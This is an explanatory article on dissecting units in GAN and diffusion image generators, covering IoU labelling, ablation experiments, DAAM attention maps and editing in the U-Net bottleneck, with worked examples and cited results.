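# Unit dissection and rule editing in diffusion models: what carries over from GANs

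## What does dissecting a GAN involve, and how does a diffusion model differ?

Unit dissection is a way to find out what individual channels in an image-generating neural network do. A researcher maps where in the picture a channel is active, labels the channel with the kind of object whose outline best fits that map, and then forces the channel off or on to see whether the object disappears or appears. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) developed the method for generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading image generators, and by 2020 researchers could also rewrite single rules in a GAN's weights. Diffusion models have since taken over much of the field. They build an image by removing noise in many small steps, so a method designed for a network that runs once may not make sense for one that runs fifty times on its own output.

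### From random numbers to a picture in one pass

A GAN has two networks that train together. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator scores images as real or generated. Training adjusts the generator until its images score like real ones. Dissection focuses on the generator because it has to represent everything that goes into a convincing image, while the discriminator only has to represent the differences between real and generated images.

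Bau and his co-workers dissected mostly Progressive GAN generators, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches or kitchens. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes one that turns 512 random numbers into a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels through 15 convolutional layers. Each convolutional layer outputs a feature map, a stack of equally sized grids of numbers. Each grid is a channel and counts as one unit. Layer 4 has 512 units, each an 8 × 8 grid, and layer 5 has 512 units, each 16 × 16. Towards the output, the grids get larger and the channels fewer, until the last layer has three channels, for red, green and blue.

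The layers form a chain, so a cut at any layer splits the generator into two functions. The first part, h, turns the random vector z into the feature map r, and the second part, f, turns r into the image x:

r = h(z), x = f(r)

f computes the image from r alone, so r must contain all the information about what the image shows, such as whether there is a tree. Dissection is a way to find out how r encodes that information. A few units might encode trees, so that changing them changes the trees and little else, or the information might be spread across all 512 units.

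### Labelling a unit

The method starts by looking for a correlation between units and concepts. The researcher generates an image and enlarges one unit's small grid of activations to the size of the picture. The pixels where the enlarged activation exceeds a threshold form the unit's mask. Bau and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each pairing of unit and concept. They picked the one that made the mask most informative about the concept, as measured by the ratio of mutual information to joint entropy on a separate set of images. The 2020 paper used a simpler rule, keeping the top 1% of the unit's activations.

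A second mask comes from a segmentation network, a separate model that labels each pixel of an image with what it shows. The network used in *GAN Dissection* could label 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. It works only from the finished image, without access to the generator.

Intersection over union (IoU) then measures how closely the two masks match. It is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either. If a unit's mask covers 60 pixels, the tree mask covers 50, and they overlap in 30, the union is 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 pixels and the IoU is 30/80 = 0.375. In practice, the pixel counts are summed over a sample of typically 1,000 images before the division, so each unit gets one score per concept. The unit takes the label of the concept with the highest score.

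An IoU of 0.375 would be a very good match in this field. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of different colours, shapes and states of clutter with an IoU of 0.34, and a unit in a living-room generator matched sofas at 0.29. The threshold for counting a unit as interpretable was much lower. The 2018 paper required an IoU above 0.05, and for some counts also a pixel accuracy above 0.75, while the 2020 paper required an IoU above 0.04. Many units can match the same concept, as in layer 4 of the living-room generator, where 65 of the 512 units matched sofas.

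Because that threshold is low, it matters whether people agree with the labels. Bau and colleagues showed human raters the image patches that most activated each of the 512 units in one living-room layer. For 201 units, at least half of the raters' labels were the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of those 201, and most raters accepted the label for 149 of them. Some of the units it missed responded to things the segmentation network had no class for, such as the white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of some pictures.

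A more serious weakness is that the measure depends on images that the segmentation network can segment correctly. An older, cruder GAN generated distorted bedrooms, and the network, which was trained on real scenes, labeled parts of them as sky and ground. As a result, some units received false labels. Filtering out the units associated with unrealistic images removed most of the problem.

What a unit matches also depends on its layer. In the living-room generator, almost no units in the first convolutional layer matched an object. Units for objects and their parts clustered in layers 4 to 7, and from layer 10 onwards units matched materials, edges and colours.

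### Forcing units off and on

A unit that activates wherever there are trees may play no part in generating them. To test whether it does, the researcher intervenes on r and lets the rest of the generator run as usual. Ablation sets the chosen units to zero, and insertion sets them to a constant k, their mean activation where the concept appears. If trees disappear under ablation and appear under insertion, the units cause the generator to produce trees.

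The average causal effect (ACE) puts a number on this. It is the amount of the concept that the segmentation network finds with the units inserted, minus the amount it finds with them ablated, averaged over images and locations:

ACE = E[concept after insertion] − E[concept after ablation]

Rare objects would always score low on such a scale, so Bau and colleagues divide by the concept's normal share of the picture. Suppose trees normally cover 0.12 of the area, 0.30 after insertion and 0.03 after ablation. The raw effect is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, and the normalised ACE is 0.27/0.12 = 2.25, of which 1.5 comes from trees that insertion added and 0.75 from trees that ablation removed. The ablation part can't exceed 1, because ablation can remove at most all of the object's normal area, but the insertion part can. So a high ACE doesn't guarantee that switching the units off removes the object from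 the picture.

Objects usually depend on several units at once, which raises the problem of finding the right set. A layer of 512 units contains more than 10³⁵ different sets of 20, far too many to try. The solution was to make the choice continuous. Each unit u gets a number α between 0 and 1 that says how strongly to intervene on it. Partial ablation multiplies the unit's activation by 1 − α, and partial insertion replaces it with αk + (1 − α)r, a blend of the inserted constant and the original value. Now the ACE varies smoothly with the α values, and gradient descent can adjust them to minimise

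−ACE(α) + λ‖α‖

where the second term penalises large interventions and so favours small sets. The search begins from the correlations: each unit's starting α is its IoU with the concept, scaled so that the best-matching unit starts at 1. After optimisation the 20 units with the largest α form the causal set.

### What the interventions did to the images

In a generator of conference rooms, ablating 20 of 512 units erased most of the people, and ablating different sets of 20 did the same for curtains and for windows. Ablating the units for tables and chairs made these objects smaller and sparser but rarely removed them. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms but as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the training photographs of a scene almost always include it, as those of conference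 rooms do chairs, but they did not test this hypothesis separately.

In the 2020 paper, removing the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees from a church generator cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed in place, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had stood. Almost half of the tree pixels remained, which suggests that the generator has other ways to draw trees. The paper has similar evidence from a kitchen generator, where one unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but many large windows appeared in pictures where that unit was inactive.

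Ablation could also repair images. For each unit in one layer, Bau and his co-workers looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, that activated it most, and in about ten minutes they picked out 20 units whose images showed obvious flaws. They measured the effect of switching these units off with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses the features of an image classifier to compare the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs; a lower FID means the two are closer. Ablating the 20 flawed units reduced the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. The test used images that strongly activated the flawed units, so 43.16 reflects worse images than the generator typically produces. Human judges found the repaired image more realistic than the original in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% for random units. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu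 and colleagues, 2019), a short record of a talk on the same work, gives different FID values (52.87, 32.11 and 52.27) but a similar proportional drop.

The effect of inserting units depended on the location. Setting 20 door units high at one spot in a church picture produced a door whose size, style and orientation suited the building, but setting the same units to the same strength in the sky or on a tree produced nothing. Bau and colleagues traced the change through the network and found that it grew from layer 4 to a peak at layer 12, and that it affected the final features more near buildings than near trees or sky. Later layers can therefore suppress an intervention within a single pass, though how they do so was an open question in 2018.

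### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model starts from the opposite process, the destruction of a picture. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that later work took as its base. Add a little random noise to a photograph, then a little more, for 1,000 steps, until only noise is left. The step number is the timestep t, so high t means a noisy image. There is no need to go through the steps one at a time, because the image at any t is a weighted sum of the clean image x₀ and a single draw of noise ε:

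xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. With that paper's noise schedule, the clean image's weight is about 0.006 at step 1,000.

Training teaches one network, the denoiser, to predict the noise. Each training step picks a photograph, a random t and a random ε, mixes them as above to get xₜ, and gives the network xₜ and t. The network outputs a prediction ε̂, and gradient descent reduces the squared difference between ε̂ and ε. This objective has no term for trees or windows, but the network must learn something about what pictures contain to separate noise from picture at high noise levels.

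To generate, the process runs backwards from pure noise. Ho and colleagues took all 1,000 steps and mixed in fresh noise at each one except the last. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a sampler (DDIM) that works with the same trained network, skips most of the steps and can do without the fresh noise. At each step it first solves the mixing equation for the clean image:

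x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

This is the predicted clean image, the finished picture that the current noise prediction implies. The sampler then mixes x̂₀ with the same ε̂ again, at the next lower noise level:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂

For example, suppose a pixel has the value −0.1 at a level where ᾱ is 0.36, so the weights on the clean image and the noise are 0.6 and 0.8. If the denoiser predicts noise of −0.5, the predicted clean value is (−0.1 + 0.4)/0.6 = 0.5. If the next level has ᾱ = 0.64, the weights become 0.8 and 0.6, and the new pixel value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.1. The pixel has moved part of the way from −0.1 to 0.5, and the denoiser now runs again on the result.

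Without the fresh noise, the starting noise determines the final image, as the random vector z does in a GAN. This helps with dissection because a researcher can generate an image from the same starting noise with and without an intervention and attribute any difference to the intervention. Diffusion models are slower than GANs, though, because they generate each image in many steps. On the hardware Song and colleagues used, generating 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels took about 20 hours with the original 1,000-step method and under a minute with a GAN. Their sampler was 10 to 50 times faster than the original method at comparable quality.

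Most of the experiments on text-to-image models involve one more stage. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a smaller grid and the other restores it. Compressing each side by a factor of 8 turns a 512 × 512 image into a 64 × 64 grid with a few channels. The diffusion model does all its noising and denoising on these grids, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the final grid into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in much of the later research, has this design.

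### Inside the denoiser

The denoiser in these models is a U-Net. Its first half, the encoder, processes the grid while shrinking it in stages, and its second half, the decoder, enlarges it back to its original size. The narrowest point between them is the bottleneck. Shrinking loses fine detail, so skip connections carry feature maps from each encoder stage directly to the matching decoder stage. *Diffusion Models and Representation Learning* (Fuest, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists recovering this detail as one purpose of these connections.

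Dissection is simpler in a Progressive GAN because the feature map at any one layer determines the image. In a diffusion model's U-Net, the output depends on both the bottleneck's feature map and what the skip connections carry around it. The sampler also uses xₜ directly in its update formula, so some information bypasses the U-Net entirely. A concept that disappears from the bottleneck could therefore still reach the image through the skip connections or xₜ.

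Two kinds of side information enter the network, by different doors. As *Generative Models* (2026) lays out for Stable Diffusion 1, the timestep enters in the residual blocks, the network's ordinary convolutional blocks, as an added vector, while the text enters through cross-attention. A text encoder first turns the prompt into one vector per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Cross-attention then computes three things with learned weight matrices: a query Q from each position in the image's feature map, and a key K and a value V from each token. Its output is

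softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Each image position compares its query with every token's key, the softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. With the prompt "a church beside an oak", positions in the upper left might put most of their weight on "oak" and so receive mainly that token's value. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) puts these layers at three levels of resolution in the latent-diffusion U-Net, so the text acts on the image at several scales. A GAN that draws only churches has nothing comparable, and the key and value matrices later became a favourite place for edits.

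Generation from text usually also relies on classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced for models that draw a requested class of object. During training they replaced the class label with an empty one in a fraction of cases, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without a label. At generation time the denoiser runs twice per step, once with the condition c and once with the empty condition ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

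ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(c) − w · ε̂(∅)

A larger guidance weight w gives images that match the condition more strongly but vary less. On 128 × 128 images with 256 steps, the FID improved from 7.27 without guidance to 2.43 at w = 0.3, then worsened to 21.53 at w = 4 as diversity fell.

With guidance, the size of an ablation's effect can depend on the guidance weight w, which has nothing to do with the unit. If switching off a unit shifts the predictions with and without the condition by the same amount, the guided prediction shifts by that amount too. If it shifts only the prediction with the condition, the guided prediction shifts by 1 + w times as much, or five times as much at w = 4.

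### What repeated runs do to a causal claim

A GAN unit produces one activation map per picture, whereas a unit in a diffusion model's U-Net produces 50 over a 50-step run, or 100 with guidance. Ho and colleagues share the denoiser's weights across all timesteps, so the unit's incoming weights stay the same, but its input changes from step to step. It might match trees at one noise level and edges at another. To compute an IoU for the unit, a researcher must choose one map or combine several. To measure an ACE, the researcher must specify whether to force the unit at every step, at one step, or over some stretch of the run.

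Each run also takes the previous run's output as input. In the single-pixel example, suppose ablating a unit changes the predicted noise from −0.5 to −0.2. The predicted clean value drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and the next value is −0.04 instead of 0.1. The denoiser then makes a new prediction for the whole image from this altered input. It may preserve or enlarge the change, or it may restore what the ablation removed, using traces in the neighbouring pixels or the prompt, which it receives at every step. In the GAN, a later layer could suppress a door, but the generator never took an almost finished image of a church as input and generated it again.

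A diffusion model also complicates the choice of image to compare with a unit's activation map. Bau and colleagues stress that a generator's unit does not detect objects, since it is active before the image exists. In a GAN, a few layers of the same pass separate the unit from the image. In a diffusion model with 50 steps, a unit active at the first step is followed by 49 more runs of the network, each of which includes that unit. The researcher can compare its early activation map with the finished image, but the score then reflects everything the later steps did. The alternative is the clean image predicted at that step, which at high noise may be too vague for a segmentation network to label reliably. Segmentation produced false sky and ground labels in distorted GAN bedrooms, so similar errors are a risk here.

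Fuest and colleagues write that diffusion models, unlike GANs, contain no fixed component that captures a representation of the data. This is a reasonable description of the design, because a diffusion model starts from noise with the same dimensions as the data, rather than from a single vector like z that summarises the image. The denoiser's channels may still correspond to objects, and one can measure whether they do.

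## Do the channels of a diffusion model line up with objects?

Dissecting a diffusion model's U-Net still means comparing a channel's activation map with the outlines of objects. The researcher must first choose which images to run, which outlines to use and which of the many timesteps to read, and these choices affect the result. Several studies have found that the U-Net's activations, taken together, contain detailed information about objects. There is much less evidence about single channels, which dissection examines.

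### Choosing images, masks and timesteps

A GAN generator takes only random numbers as input, so Bau and colleagues dissected it on the images it generated. A denoiser takes any noisy image, so a researcher can start from a photograph, add noise up to level t with the mixing equation, run the denoiser once and record every channel. People have already outlined the objects in many photographs, so no segmentation network is needed. Running the denoiser once also takes much less computation than generating an image from scratch.

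One problem with noised photographs is that part of the original image remains. Under the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the clean image has a weight of about 0.99 at t = 50, 0.72 at t = 250 and 0.04 at t = 800. A channel that is active on a tree at t = 50 may just be detecting a tree that is plainly visible in its input, as a channel in an image classifier would. Another problem is that so little of the photograph is left at t = 800 that the denoiser could produce quite a different picture if it continued from there, so the photograph's outlines would be the wrong ones to compare with. Generated images avoid both problems because the noisy input at every step is an earlier stage of the final picture. They are suited to studying how a model draws a tree, while noised photographs can be used to study what its channels can tell apart.

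With generated images, the outlines can come from the finished image or from the predicted clean image. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, outlined objects by hand in 100 images from Stable Diffusion, and the segmentation network Mask2Former matched those outlines with a mean IoU of 0.84 for the 80 kinds of object in its training data. False labels like those in the distorted GAN bedrooms are therefore less of a worry, at least for finished images. A channel could be scored against both kinds of outline. If it matched the early prediction well but the finished image poorly, that would suggest that later steps moved or replaced the object.

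The threshold needs attention too. *Network Dissection*, the 2017 method for image classifiers on which GAN dissection builds, keeps the top 0.5% of a channel's activations, as *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes. In a denoiser, the size of the activations depends on the noise. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, found that more noise made the average activations in the U-Net's middle block larger while leaving their relative proportions mostly unchanged. A single threshold for the whole run would then select mainly the noisy steps. The remedy is a separate threshold for each channel u and timestep t, which gives a mask M(u,t) and a score for each concept c with outlines S(c):

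IoU(u, c, t) = Σ |M(u,t) ∩ S(c)| / Σ |M(u,t) ∪ S(c)|

where the sums run over the sample of images. A percentage threshold has a drawback of its own, since even a channel that is nearly silent at some timestep gets a mask from its top 0.5%, so the researcher should record the size of the activations as well.

The segmentation network in GAN dissection had 390 labels, so scoring each of a layer's 512 channels against every label produced about 200,000 scores. Repeating this at 50 timesteps produces about 10 million, and some of them will be high by chance. It would be safer to choose each channel's label and timestep on one set of images and measure the IoU on another.

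### What a pixel classifier can read from the activations

Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021) reported the founding result on objects in diffusion activations in *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*. They studied models trained without labels on photographs of one kind of subject, such as horses or faces. They labelled every pixel in a few photographs by hand, using 21 classes for horses, including mane, hoof and saddle, and 34 for faces.

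They looked only at the U-Net's decoder, because its 18 blocks also receive the encoder's activations through the skip connections. For one block at one timestep, they enlarged the feature maps to the size of the image, so that each pixel had one number per channel. They then trained a small neural network on 20 images to predict each pixel's class from these numbers. Its mean IoU on 20 other images measured how well the block's activations at that timestep could be used to predict object classes.

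Activations from low t predicted the classes best, and those from high t were generally uninformative. Blocks in the middle of the decoder predicted them best at every timestep. As t fell, scores began to rise earlier for large objects than for small ones. Deeper blocks were more useful for large objects, and shallower blocks were more useful for small ones.

Baranchuk and colleagues attribute the poor scores at high t to the image's global structure not having emerged yet. With noised photographs, a simpler explanation is that the input at t = 800 contains almost nothing of the photograph. The low scores therefore don't show that the early steps of a real generation lack information about where objects will go.

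For their final method they joined the activations of five blocks at t = 50, 150 and 250, which gave 8,448 numbers per pixel, and let ten small classifiers vote on each pixel's class. They compared it with two methods that use the activations of a GAN, in this case StyleGAN2. In DatasetGAN, people label a few generated images, a pixel classifier learns from the generator's activations, and its predictions on tens of thousands of new images serve as training data for an ordinary segmentation network. GAN inversion finds random inputs that approximately reproduce real photographs and uses the activations they produce. The scores are mean IoUs on real photographs:

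| Photographs | Classes | Labelled images | Diffusion activations | DatasetGAN | GAN inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 28 | 40 | 0.494 | 0.313 | 0.139 |
| Faces | 34 | 20 | 0.591 | 0.570 | 0.517 |
| Cats | 15 | 30 | 0.537 | 0.365 | 0.214 |
| Horses | 21 | 30 | 0.650 | 0.454 | 0.177 |

The diffusion method still scored 0.569 on horses with only ten labelled pictures, but some of its lead over DatasetGAN comes from the training images. DatasetGAN has to learn from generated pictures. When the diffusion classifier also learned from GAN pictures, its score for cats fell from 0.537 to 0.411, not far above DatasetGAN's 0.365. Its remaining lead was larger for bedrooms (0.120) and horses (0.146). Other networks also produce good pixel features. A masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in missing patches of an image, scored 0.524 on cats and 0.634 on horses.

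### Combining timesteps

Joining the activations from several timesteps does not always work best. Rosnati, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Robust semi-supervised segmentation with timestep ensembling diffusion models*, tested this on outlining lungs in chest X-rays. They trained a simple pixel classifier on one timestep at a time, from t = 1 to t = 800, and found that low timesteps worked best, especially on X-rays that came from different sources than the labelled ones. With very few labelled images, t = 1 alone beat the method of Baranchuk and colleagues on X-rays from those other sources.

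Rosnati and colleagues then trained one classifier for all eight timesteps and averaged its predictions. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two masks divided by the sum of their areas. With a single labelled X-ray, averaging scored 80.3 out of 100 on one outside dataset, against 70.3 for joining the same eight timesteps and 63.3 for the original method. On X-rays from the same source as the labelled one, joining and averaging did about equally well (93.7 and 93.1). Joining probably did worse on the outside dataset because it gives the classifier far more inputs, and so more ways to fit peculiarities of the few labelled images.

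The preference for t = 1 may not extend to other blocks or pictures, because a lung is a large, regular shape and the X-ray is almost free of noise at t = 1. In the middle block of the denoiser that Kadkhodaie and colleagues studied, the average activations fell towards zero as the noise disappeared, so a dissection restricted to t = 1 would have found almost nothing there.

More recent work still joins activations across timesteps and blocks. In *Diffusion-Driven Two-Stage Active Learning for Low-Budget Semantic Segmentation*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) use the joined activations to decide which pixels a person should label, with a total budget averaging about one pixel per image, spread over ten rounds. They first pick pixels that represent the whole collection, then choose those whose predicted class varies most when the noise changes. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods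 on four datasets, including street scenes.

The choice of layer within a block also matters. *Not All Diffusion Model Activations Have Been Evaluated as Discriminative Features* (2024) reports that activations differ in detail even between layers of the same resolution. In its example from SDXL, a larger successor of Stable Diffusion, the activations at one spot on a horse resembled those of the nearby background more than those of the horse's neck further away. Some of the similarity between activations is therefore due to location rather than to the object. If an object usually appears in the same part of the picture, a channel that responds to that location could be mislabeled as responding to the object.

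### From all channels to one

A pixel classifier like that of Baranchuk and colleagues shows that the activations contain information about objects, but not that any one channel carries it. Suppose channel A is active on trees and on anything bright, and channel B only on anything bright. Dissection would label neither channel "tree", since A's strongest activations may lie on bright sky and B responds only to brightness. A classifier could still find the trees exactly by subtracting B from A.

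The presence of this information is also less surprising than it sounds, because the input at low t is a nearly clean photograph that clearly shows the objects. But the classifier needs only a small number of labelled images, which is evidence that the U-Net has rearranged the pixels into a form from which object classes are easy to learn. GAN dissection makes the stronger claim that individual channels match individual object classes.

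No study appears to have scored individual channels of a diffusion U-Net by IoU, though the search for one was limited. The closest evidence comes from Kadkhodaie and colleagues, who trained a U-Net of about 13 million parameters on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Their model has no text input or attention layers, and it doesn't receive the timestep. They examined the 512 channels of its middle block, averaging each channel over all positions to get one number per channel for each image.

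To measure how selective a channel is, they collected its values c over n images and calculated the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ|c|)² / (n · Σc²)

If a channel has the same positive value for k images and zero for the rest, this equals k/n. A channel equally active on 500 of 50,000 images would score 0.01, and one equally active on all of them would score 1. The 512 channels fell into two groups. Some were active on most images and seemed to represent common properties such as brightness and general layout. Others were active on only a small fraction, and the images that activated them most shared a visible feature, such as dog faces, a bird on a branch, a rectangular lattice or left-right symmetry.

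A dog-face channel seems similar to the sofa units in GANs, but many of the selective channels matched a pattern or composition rather than a kind of object. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues grouped images by their 512 channel averages, dogs clustered by pose rather than breed, and cars by the direction they faced. Kadkhodaie and colleagues conclude that the patterns useful for removing noise are not object identities. The GAN researchers trained each model on one kind of scene, so the difference may come as much from the training photographs as from the type of model. Averaging over positions also removes the location information required to compute an IoU, so the averages don't show whether the dog-face channel is active on the dog's face or elsewhere in the picture.

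A channel's most activating images can also fail to show what it does at lower activations, as happened in GAN dissection. People who saw the top 20 images for one living-room unit called it a sofa unit. The automatic method, which used 1,000 images, labeled it a ceiling unit because it counted many weaker activations on ceilings. The dog-face channel could likewise have other uses at lower activations.

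### Attention maps as outlines for words

Text-to-image models offer a different kind of map, one for each word of the prompt. In cross-attention, every image position distributes its weights over the words, so a word's map shows how much weight each position gives it. Tang and colleagues turned these maps into masks with DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps). DAAM enlarges a word's maps from every layer, attention head and timestep to the size of the image and adds them up. The word's mask consists of the pixels where the sum reaches a fixed fraction of its maximum.

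To test the masks, they generated 100 images from captions of real photographs and 100 from similar captions with the nouns swapped at random. They outlined by hand each object named by a countable noun in the prompt. With the fraction at 0.4, the masks' mean IoU over all nouns was 0.607 for ordinary captions and 0.583 for scrambled ones. A mask covering the whole image scored 0.211 and 0.193, so the maps follow the objects. Changing the fraction to 0.3 or 0.5 shifted the result by only a few hundredths.

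Tang and colleagues also found that every layer and timestep improved the masks, whereas Baranchuk and colleagues found that activations at high t were generally uninformative. DAAM works on generated images, which develop from the noise in the early steps, and it is given the words in advance. Either difference could explain why the early steps helped.

An IoU of 0.6 is far above that of the best GAN units, such as the dining-room table unit at 0.34, but the comparison favors DAAM, whose masks pool the whole network's attention over the whole run. The masks don't show which channel draws the object. The maps also overlap considerably. Two unrelated words from the same prompt had maps with a mean IoU of 0.475, though that average includes articles and punctuation, which attend to most of the image. When a prompt named two objects of different kinds, the maps of the two nouns overlapped by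 only 0.229. For similar objects, such as a giraffe and a zebra, they overlapped by 0.467, and the model drew both objects less often (in 52% of images, against 61% for objects of different kinds).

The attention maps for adjectives spread beyond the nouns they modify. For "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" covered much of the picture. When Tang and colleagues kept the attention maps fixed and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden", the shed changed along with the shovel. The map would have been a poor outline of the shovel, but in this case it correctly indicated that the adjective affected more than the shovel.

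DAAM maps only words in the prompt, though the attention formula could compare the image's queries with the key of any word. *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models* (2024) extends the maps to object names that aren't in the prompt. A researcher could then look for the trees in a picture whose prompt was only "a church".

### How much an IoU label is worth

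Dissection counts a channel as interpretable at an IoU of 0.04 or 0.05. The cut-off is this low partly because the masks are small. If the mask is the top 0.5% of activations, it covers roughly 0.5% of the pixels. For a concept that fills 10% of the pixels, even a mask that lies entirely on the concept can reach only 0.5/10 = 0.05. A random mask of that size would score about 0.005, so 0.04 is a fairly strong match. For a concept that fills 1% of the pixels, the best possible score is 0.5, so 0.04 is a weak match. The cut-off is therefore much stricter for large objects than for small ones.

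When the threshold can be chosen freely, as in GAN dissection, masks can be much larger, and a mask of the whole image would score an IoU of 0.10 for a concept that fills 10% of it. Bau and colleagues avoid this by choosing the most informative threshold, since a mask of the whole image is not informative. Still, an IoU is hard to interpret without the score of an uninformative mask for comparison, such as the whole-image score that Tang and colleagues give.

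*Network Dissection* (2017) answers the objection to the cut-off by noting that a different threshold changes the number of labelled units in every network. The extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), adds that the ranking of the networks stays the same. This is a good defence of comparing networks, the method's main use at the time. It doesn't help much with the claim that a particular channel is a tree channel, which is the claim that matters for removing trees.

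The fixed list of labels is a separate problem. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating written descriptions of neurons, lists three limits of the original method: it needs images with an outline for every concept, it can only use labels from its list, and it gives each neuron a single concept. Both 2017 papers acknowledge the second limit and say a longer list will follow. The extended version also acknowledges that a unit may detect several concepts, but keeps only the top-ranked one. A single label is even more restrictive for a diffusion channel, which might need a different one at each timestep.

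Open-vocabulary segmentation, in which the user types in what to look for, partly solves the second problem. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Mask2Former's mean IoU dropped from 0.840 to 0.325 when the nouns included objects outside its 80 classes. CLIPSeg, which accepts any phrase, dropped only from 0.786 to 0.716. A dissection that used CLIPSeg could test for almost any visible object, but someone must still think of the phrase, and a property such as left-right symmetry has no outline to segment. More candidate labels also mean more chance matches. Labels can be useful without being exactly right, however. When the automatic GAN labels were checked against human ones, 104 of 154 matched the word people chose, and most of the rest differed only slightly, such as "ottoman" for "sofa".

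Even when a channel's label fits perfectly, the channel may play no part in drawing the object. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must alter how the network handles the concept. IoU tests only the first condition. Freiesleben judges the evidence for single units very weak on both, because the units often match their concepts poorly and do not play the concepts' role in the network. He also cites the philosopher Räz, who finds the evidence from dissection and related methods compelling but wants researchers to combine several methods.

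For GANs, ablation provides at least part of the second test, because switching off the tree units removed about half of the trees and left the buildings intact. The same test is harder to interpret in a diffusion model. In pilot experiments, Tang and colleagues found that even small perturbations led to significantly different images, which is one reason they turned to attention maps. If a tree disappears after an ablation, it may be because the whole image changed. To rule this out, the researcher would have to switch off the same number of random channels, from the same starting noise, and check that the trees remain.

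## Why does editing the U-Net bottleneck change meaning?

Tang and colleagues found that small perturbations of a diffusion model can change the whole image. Editing a picture therefore requires a place in the network where a change alters one attribute and leaves the rest alone. The best-known candidate is the bottleneck, the U-Net's deepest layer. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) showed that adding the right numbers to the bottleneck's activations makes a face smile. They called the space of these activations h-space.

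### The search for a substitute for the GAN latent space

A GAN generates pictures from vectors, which make up its latent space. By 2022, researchers could find a direction in that space that added a smile to one face and usually worked on others. Editing a real photograph was harder because they first had to find a vector that reproduced it, a step called inversion. *FLUID* (2025), a method for disguising faces in photographs, attributes inaccurate GAN inversion to the vector having far fewer numbers than the image. Improving the inversion takes extra work, such as fine-tuning the GAN on each photograph.

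Diffusion models have the opposite strengths. When the DDIM sampler adds no fresh noise, it can run backwards from a photograph to a starting noise, and running it forwards again reproduces the photograph almost exactly. But changing the starting noise directly tends to distort the image. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) compared the bottleneck with the starting noise by averaging the difference between smiling and non-smiling faces in each. A few labelled examples gave a usable smile direction in the bottleneck, while a similar result in the starting noise took more than 200.

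Kwon and colleagues chose the bottleneck because it has the smallest grid in the U-Net, sits just before the decoder starts enlarging the image, and has no skip connection feeding directly into it. When they trained edits at the other layers, those at the first six hardly changed the image. Edits at the layers on either side of the bottleneck produced the desired changes but were hard to tune, and edits further into the decoder left severe artifacts.

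### Why a shift in the predicted noise nearly cancels

A simpler plan would be to edit the denoiser's output, the predicted noise ε̂. To explain why this fails, Kwon and colleagues split the DDIM update into two terms:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · P + D

P is the predicted clean image x̂₀, and D = √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂ is the direction term, which puts some of the predicted noise back. Since ε̂ has a minus sign in P and a plus sign in D, adding a shift Δε to it pushes the two terms in opposite directions. The next image changes by

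Δxₜ₋₁ = (−√ᾱₜ₋₁ · √(1 − ᾱₜ) / √ᾱₜ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁)) · Δε

Suppose ᾱ is 0.50 at t and 0.52 at t − 1. The P term contributes −0.721 times the shift and the D term +0.693 times, so the image moves by 0.028 times the shift. Applying the shift to P alone moves the image by 0.721 times the shift, about 25 times as far.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the remainder is negligible when the noise levels of consecutive steps are close together. It is larger when the sampler skips steps: a jump from 0.50 to 0.60 leaves 0.142. The proof also covers only a single step, and small changes can add up over a run. To see how, divide the update by √ᾱₜ₋₁ and write s for the ratio of the noise weight to the image weight, √(1 − ᾱ)/√ᾱ. The update becomes

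xₜ₋₁/√ᾱₜ₋₁ = xₜ/√ᾱₜ − (sₜ − sₜ₋₁) · ε̂

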